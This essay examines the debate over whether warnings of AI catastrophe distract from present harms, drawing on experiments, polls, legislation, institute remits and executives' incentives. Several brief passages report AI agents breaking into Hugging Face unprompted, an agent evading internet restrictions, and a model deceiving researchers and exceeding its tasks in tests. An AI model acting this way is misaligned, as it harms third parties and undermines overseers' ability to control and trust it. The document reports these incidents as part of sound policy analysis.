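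Even a large trial of novices would not show how much AI helps virologists in state laboratories. To measure that, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, define success at something nobody has done before, and avoid creating a danger in the process. Until someone manages this, the best evidence may come from a criminal investigation. If the police stopped a plot and recovered the plotters' conversations with a chatbot, they could see whether it had solved a problem the plotters had been unable to solve themselves. A series of foiled plots in which the plotters had consulted chatbots and still made no progress would support the sceptics.

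Few people doubt that AI helps cyberattackers, so the disagreement is over how much extra damage it causes. Sceptics would have to reconsider if AI agents regularly succeeded against networks with alert defenders, or if an open-weight model completed "The Last Ones" and losses from attacks by people with no record of hacking then rose sharply. If such a model circulated for a year or two and those losses stayed level, people who expect disaster would have to explain why.

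## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made it in March 2023. That June, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* told people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how risks are judged in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Ethan Mollick was still making a version of the argument in November 2026. Evidence can count for or against the argument because it is a claim about cause and effect.

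### The argument and its premises

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put it in a stricter form:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
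   - AI companies steer that discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate on laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it does distract them.

The first premise is entirely empirical. For each effect, a critic has to show both that it is happening and that talk of existential risk is causing it. The second premise also depends on facts, though it looks like a point of logic. It is false if people can give more attention to one danger without giving less to another.

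Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate, as in debates about other industries, though tobacco and energy companies used their prominence to play risks down. Politicians have continued to act on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

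They accept that there may be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its money on cleaning the training data, while one worried about extinction might think that useless. But they still judge the argument largely unsupported.

The paper's evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests. A few laws against deepfakes show that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but they don't show how many more laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

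An example shows when the second premise holds. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about catastrophe and 80 about present harms, and warnings then raise catastrophe's share to 40%. If the total stays at 100, the number of articles on present harms falls to 60. But if the warnings also make editors more interested in AI and the total rises to 150, the number on present harms rises to 90. Coverage of present harms falls only if the total grows by less than a third.

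Even a sound version of the argument would not show that people should stop warning about catastrophe. That conclusion also requires the value judgement that the attention taken from present harms matters more than the attention drawn to extreme risks. Someone who believed Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade could accept every premise and still think the distraction well worth it.

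### An experiment with headlines

The best direct test of the argument comes from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

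Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read five about its immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

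Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. They realised that this question mixed up probability and importance, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

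The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The results for immediate harms were mixed, though the same headlines should have lowered those ratings if the distraction argument were right about public concern.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
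|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear to succeed by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

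Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one increase is statistically significant. The one decrease deserves more attention than one would guess from the article's title. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. One would expect such a decrease if extinction made bias and misinformation seem minor by comparison.

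The third experiment did not repeat the result. Its figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large fall but not a small one. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points. If warnings of extinction make present harms seem less important, reading a few of them probably has only a slight effect.

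In the third experiment, people also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. A scale that stops at ten leaves little room to record the difference.

### What the experiment could not test

The participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Even the control group had lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were on front pages around the world. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. If the 2023 warnings had changed what people cared about, they would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

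Rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk, but attention and money are limited. A better test would have participants divide a fixed budget between preventing an engineered pandemic and checking hiring tools. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings and asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the three ratings.

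The participants were also volunteers from a commercial survey site, not civil servants, editors or charity directors. Someone in charge of a research budget might react differently to the same headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems. The evidence supports this conclusion, which is more careful than the article's title.

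### Worry and salience

Opinion polls cannot isolate the effect of warnings, but they show that worry about present harms has not collapsed. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) describes a survey of 5,062 American adults that began on 28 September, less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Half of the respondents were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

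Another poll, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), found that 64% of Americans hold that view. People might say so because they fear superintelligence or because they fear losing their jobs, so the answer is evidence of unease about AI but does not show which danger they have in mind.

People can tell a pollster that they are worried about AI without ranking it above other problems. AI's salience, meaning how high people rank it as an issue, is very low. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" in August and September 2026, and less than half a percent did in May, June and July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

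That category covers all computers and technology, so the share for AI alone may be smaller. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment" instead, but that also got only 1% in September, as did terrorism. Neither warnings of extreme risks nor warnings of near-term harms have much changed what Americans put first.

The September survey began a week before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation's full effect, if it had one, would appear later. But the public gave present harms so little priority that warnings of catastrophe cannot have reduced it much.

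Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction from AI have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate such warnings to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want more public action on AI, but this result would be inconvenient for many of their allies.

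If extinction is the theme least likely to rouse people, it is a poor distraction from the themes that do. The result does suggest another kind of crowding out, because a campaign that spends money on advertisements about extinction cannot spend it on advertisements about jobs, even if the public's views do not change.

People seem readiest to oppose AI when it affects their own neighbourhood. Jones (2026) found in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre near them, and 48% were strongly opposed. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei interprets such hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic fears. He may be partly right, but people can also object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills.

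### What the press covered

Two events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how much coverage present harms and warnings of catastrophe get. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone telling them to. The break-in made some headlines, but far fewer than Coxon's resignation two months later, with its forecast that AI might kill everyone.

Editors could prefer Coxon's story to the attack for ordinary reasons, without having any view on which danger was greater. Hacking is in the news nearly every day, and the attack did no obvious harm to the public. Coxon's story centred on someone who had given up a good deal of money, and it raised the question of why executives were building something they thought might kill people.

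The comparison supports part of the distraction argument, since it suggests that dramatic predictions get more coverage than better-documented events. But most of the news about the attack came in July and August, so an announcement in September cannot have displaced it. The attack was also an early example of loss of control, the danger that worried Coxon, rather than a present harm of the sort that Gebru or Philip Ball has in mind. Coverage of his resignation may have told people about the attack who had missed the earlier news.

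His warning also gave the critics an occasion to make their own case. Gary Marcus, Branko Marcetic and Ball all wrote about AI's present harms that autumn while arguing against the predictions of doom, and they would probably have had fewer readers in a quieter month. In this way, total coverage can grow even as a larger share of it is about catastrophe.

A proper test would count articles on subjects such as biased hiring or AI-made sexual images in the weeks before and after 8 September, and compare the counts with those for the same weeks in earlier years. A fall that began with the resignation would be good evidence of crowding out. Impressions of the coverage are not enough, because people remember the big story and not the smaller ones it replaced.

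### Two research communities

Researchers have only so many hours, so distraction is easy to imagine among them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* offers the first large count of their output. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched more than 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They classified each paper by its vocabulary:

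- 2,874 used only the vocabulary of safety;
- 2,959 used only that of ethics;
- 609 used both.

The near-equal totals make it hard to claim that safety research has driven out ethics research. A smaller effect is still possible, because ethics research might have grown faster without the competition. The count also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. "Safety" here includes work on making today's models robust against errors and manipulation, so many of the safety papers are not about catastrophe.

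Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of co-authors no more than five steps long connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

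Other results make the gap look narrower. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the exchange is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how academic networks are structured. Roytburg and Miller also classified 51% of authors with two or more papers as having done work that used the vocabulary of both fields.

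The separation between the ethics and safety communities does not show that safety work is displacing ethics work. Showing displacement would require evidence that researchers or grants moved from ethics to safety after the warnings of 2023. The separation could still affect policy, because a minister who asks one community for advice may never hear from the other.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what people disagree about when they argue over AI's dangers. The researchers used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests who appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, between 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and identified the premises where the two arguments first diverged.

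| Share of basic disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

On both subjects the guests disagreed mainly about how the world works and what will happen next. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. On AI companions, the guests also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

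These results make the two camps look less like opponents with incompatible values. At least on this podcast, the job losses that critics prefer to discuss are as much a forecast as extinction is. The guests also discussed both, which matters for the distraction argument. The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships.

But Koçak and colleagues compared people who were hopeful about a danger with people who were fearful about the same danger. Someone who thinks extinction and job loss are both real dangers may still put one first because of his values, and their method would not detect that. The guests on one podcast, many of them scientists and engineers, are also a narrow sample of the public debate.

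### The British institute drops bias

The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from government. In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute, now known as AISI. Its announced remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

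To anyone who accepts the distraction argument, this looks like what the critics predicted. A public body with a budget and expert staff officially stopped concentrating on a present harm so that it could do more about extreme ones.

The timing, however, suggests a different cause. Talk of extinction peaked in 2023, and the government responded by creating an institute whose remit included bias. It removed bias from the remit 15 months later, after Donald Trump had returned to office and days after the Paris summit. At the summit the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told other governments that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The British government also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington. It did not say that it had changed the institute to please the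 Americans, so that explanation remains an inference.

The institute's new list does not favour future harms over present ones either. It includes fraud and images of child abuse, and criminals were already using AI for both. Unlike bias, which had become politically divisive, these are crimes that a government of any party can promise to fight. AISI has also continued to work on other social questions, and its researchers helped run the large 2025 study of political persuasion by chatbots. Bias remained on the government's agenda after leaving the institute's, because British regulators kept their legal powers over discrimination and personal data.

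### The American changes

On his first day in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order covered discrimination and fraud, and it also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Revoking it therefore weakened protection against both present and extreme harms.

In March, *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, had sent its outside research partners new instructions. These dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In July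 the administration directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risks.

A change of politics explains these changes much better than warnings of catastrophe do, because it explains why both camps lost. If the warnings had caused the cuts, one would expect officials to have cited them and to have given more support to people who worried about losing control of AI. Instead the administration removed the word "safety", which those people use to name their field, and treated their warnings as an obstacle to innovation.

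They did not lose equally, as the renamed American centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and was asked in the Action Plan to test the most powerful models for such dangers. In both countries, the subjects that governments kept were close to the ones that Eric Schmidt and Gates warn about. The idea that AI might help hostile states and terrorists may have influenced what governments kept, though it probably did not cause them to drop work on bias.

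That is a more limited form of crowding out than the critics usually describe, and it comes from the security framing rather than from talk of extinction. Work on bias would probably not have fared better without that framing. An administration that objected to research on fairness would have objected just as much if nobody had mentioned bioterrorism, and might then have closed the institute.

International bodies have narrowed their focus too. Roytburg and Miller complain that the *International AI Safety Report* largely neglected bias. They cite the 2025 edition, which did discuss bias. Their complaint better fits the 2026 edition, which leaves bias to other assessments.

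### What lawmakers did in the same years

Laws are a useful measure because legislators have limited time and because laws, unlike speeches, show what they were prepared to act on. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a *single incident*. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

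Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the millions that Amodei fears, but the requirement of a "single incident" excludes much more than the casualty threshold does. In the earlier invented example, biased hiring tools cost ten million applicants $500 each, or $5 billion in total. That is five times the financial threshold, but the law would not count it because the loss is spread over millions of separate decisions and is not property damage. A definition like this leaves out almost all accumulative risk.

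Lawmakers dealt with many present harms separately, however, and often more strictly.

| Measure | Harm | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | Makes publication a crime; platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | Large developers must publish safety plans; all must report serious incidents |
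| California's SB 243, October 2025 | Companion chatbots that harm children or suicidal users | Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide; victims can sue |
| EU Omnibus, July 2026 | AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Bans such uses of AI from December 2026 |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | Loss of a job through an automated decision | Employers may not leave the decision to AI alone |

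Newsom signed SB 53 and the chatbot law within about two weeks of each other, so passing the first evidently did not keep California from passing the second. SB 53 is also, in some respects, the least strict law in the table. It requires developers to disclose their precautions and report what goes wrong, but it does not stop them from releasing a dangerous model, whereas the laws on intimate images forbid the harmful act itself.

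Legislators understand present harms better than catastrophic risks, which partly explains this difference. They know what a faked sexual image is and who has suffered from it, so they can write a ban. They were still trying to find out what developers knew about catastrophic risks. The feedback that makes present harms easier to correct also seems to make them easier to legislate against.

Some efforts to regulate present harms have been less successful. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on automated management decisions in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. The EU's treatment of recruitment tools is better evidence for the critics. The EU's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which include assessing catastrophic risks, began to apply in August 2025, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for recruitment systems.

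The European Commission's reasons for delaying the rules on recruitment tools were that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Neither reason has anything to do with extinction, though a job applicant in Europe could fairly conclude that lawmakers had put extreme risks first. People who worried about catastrophe had nothing to gain from leaving these tools unregulated for longer.

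### Amodei's narrow testing law

Amodei's proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would change the balance between the two kinds of law. He argues that requiring companies to publish their precautions, as SB 53 does, is no longer enough, and compares powerful models with aircraft, which need a safety certificate before carrying passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block or withdraw a model that failed.

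Under the plan, a model could fail only on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, not on discrimination, false information or job losses. If Congress adopted the plan, the strongest power in American AI law would apply only to extreme risks.

Keeping the list short makes sense for two reasons. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a government that could ban a model for being "biased" would be tempted to ban models whose answers it disliked. The Trump administration's instructions on "ideological bias" make this a realistic worry. Testing before release also suits some dangers better than others. The ability to explain how to make a pathogen is a property of the model, whereas discrimination in hiring also depends on the employer's instructions and the applicants being assessed.

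That second reason is only partly convincing. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring without involving any employer, so a developer could run a similar test before release. A poor result might justify a published warning or a correction even if it did not justify a ban.

Amodei discusses jobs in a separate part of the essay, and Anthropic published a framework on job displacement alongside its proposal for testing. Amodei wants governments to collect much better data on jobs lost to AI, make up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and give employers tax incentives to keep their staff. If the losses are large and permanent, he would support long-term payments to much of the workforce, perhaps through a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

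These measures could cost far more than testing models, so he doesn't seem to treat job losses as a side issue. But he proposes stopping the product over extreme risks, while for job losses he mostly proposes slowing the damage and compensating people. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may think those priorities should be reversed, although a government could hardly block a model because it was good at office work.

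## Whether the speakers' interests explain their warnings

Amodei has a lot of money at stake in how governments regulate AI. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, he and six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, but they still have an interest in the company's power and reputation.

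Critics accuse AI executives of using warnings to advertise their products, to obtain rules that suit large companies, or to blame hostile users for harm. Each motive would lead to different conduct, so the accusations can be checked separately, although people often treat them as one.

### Fear as advertising

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can sell a product, because anyone who believes AI could wipe out civilisation will readily believe it can deal with their work emails. He does not accuse the speakers of lying, because a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Emily Bender is harsher, and calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate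 says*, 2026).

The pattern goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. OpenAI later released the model without any obvious disaster, and the episode mainly made people curious about the company, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. The column compares this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos only to a few vetted companies while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so there was more reason to withhold it than GPT-2.

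Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they were about efficiency and helping people start businesses. This is evidence against the idea that fear sells AI, because if it did, we would expect companies to use it most when they address customers and investors.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is harder to interpret, because companies list every danger they can think of in case investors sue over one they left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the risk section in Quantinuum's filing is 50,400 words long, although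 the company makes quantum computers and has never claimed that they threaten human survival.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very great, complained that the same prospectus played down the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping AI under control as an ordinary technical problem, making Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic softened its message for the readers whose money it most wanted, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its warnings were hype.

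Marketing also doesn't explain why a company would choose to warn about bioterrorism, since few customers want a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is a much better advertisement, because an employer may take it to mean that AI could cut the wage bill. Anyone who dismisses the warnings about weapons as marketing should therefore be at least as suspicious of executives' warnings about jobs.

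Recruitment is a more plausible benefit. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher on OpenAI's risk council, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments help the leading laboratories recruit "certain types of folks". Someone who believes that AI will decide humanity's future may prefer working on it to a better-paid job elsewhere. But these arguments would attract only people who believe them, so the companies would end up with many employees who sincerely hold these views.

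### Rules that suit large companies

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can gain from strict rules because the cost of complying does not grow in proportion to a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they could take up a start-up's entire budget, but they would equal about 0.06% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model could hurt open-weight developers even more, because they cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

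In October 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned a year later against letting companies use safety to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". He was investigating several of the same companies at the time.

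OpenAI's record on the European Union's AI Act suggests that the big developers do not welcome strict laws, as they would if the charge were right. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models, at a time when the United States was not about to pass strict rules. But OpenAI had sought lighter rules in the EU, where a law was close. A paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* published in June 2023, argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Altman also said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back.

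Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects instead that executives talked about extinction in 2023 to draw lawmakers' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, which the AI Act was about to address. But OpenAI's paper predates that year's letters, and its case did not depend on extinction. The final Act also gained duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so if the executives meant their warnings to keep the law away from their own products, the plan did not work.

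In 2024 AI companies disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Although the bill would rarely have applied to small companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs after legislators removed the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

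Anthropic's later conduct fits the charge a little better, because it has spent money to get rules passed. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. A rival group with over $100 million, funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among others, supports candidates who want light regulation. But a company trying to keep small rivals out would have wanted the rules to cover them, and Anthropic backed SB 53, which puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei says the company argued for exempting smaller developers from those duties to protect start-ups.

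Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments bend regulation to the companies' benefit. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. The national interest argument depends on fear of rivals, but none of the three depends on fear of extinction, so the charge of regulatory capture applies more to warnings about hostile states than to those about terrorists or disobedient machines.

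A company can also influence regulation by choosing its own auditor. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies have not asked for more oversight by his former agency. They promise to set the terms of their audits and pick the auditors. Stosz also has an interest in who does the testing, because he now works for an organisation that tests models for these companies. Even so, this part of the charge of regulatory capture is well supported.

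### Blaming the user

A company that describes the danger as a hostile person using a neutral tool makes the harm look like that person's fault. It can then treat deaths as a matter for the police rather than for its own designers and lawyers. DAIR's 2023 statement insisted on the builders' responsibility for the same reason.

The best evidence for the charge is a lawsuit unrelated to terrorism. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In its court filing, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and unauthorised use of the product. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else. Defendants often plead this way, but the case shows that a developer can benefit from describing harm as "misuse".

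If companies warned about terrorists mainly to escape blame, we would expect them to oppose liability for what terrorists do with their models. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which would have allowed the state to sue after a catastrophe, fits that prediction, but Anthropic's eventual support for the bill does not.

The warnings may also make a company's legal position worse, so a company that mainly wanted to avoid responsibility would have been wiser to say less. A developer that has said for years that its model might help someone build a biological weapon can hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen such use. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they *knowingly* built models capable of catastrophic harm.

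### Cheap acts and costly ones

Statements are weak evidence of sincerity because they cost so little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing. Actions are more informative, provided that an insincere company would have been unlikely to take them. Bayes' rule expresses this as

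odds of sincerity after an act = odds before × P(act if sincere) / P(act if insincere)

Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If both kinds of company would sign a harmless pledge, signing it doesn't change those odds. If a sincere company would withhold a finished model 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, withholding a model raises the odds of sincerity to three to one. These percentages are invented, but they show why one should ask whether a company would have done the same thing out of self-interest alone.

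| Act | Cost to the company | How self-interest could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, September 2026 | None until Congress passes a law | A federal law might replace stricter state laws |
| Signing the White House accord, September 2026 | Very little | It pleases the president and may delay legislation |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Weeks of delay to its best models | Another break-in would bring more investigations |
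| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales lost to competitors | Customers do not want a tool that exceeds its instructions |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Close to 5% of the cost of running some models | An attack made with its model could ruin it |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the clearest example of an act that required little of those who took part. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no detailed standards for the auditors. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in KSL's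 *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

Some people who fear catastrophe distrust such promises as much as the sceptics do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

OpenAI gave up more through its pauses. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got round its internet restrictions. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A company would be unlikely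 to give up a product over a danger it had invented.

Ordinary prudence could still explain these decisions. A carmaker with faulty brakes would also delay a launch by a few weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed once OpenAI had cut the models' internet access, and that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaving agents seriously, but they provide little evidence about terrorists, because the company's own systems caused the trouble in each case.

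Anthropic has weakened at least one of its safety promises. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this change from a company that puts its market position first, but also from a sincere company that thinks pausing on its own would only let someone more reckless take the lead.

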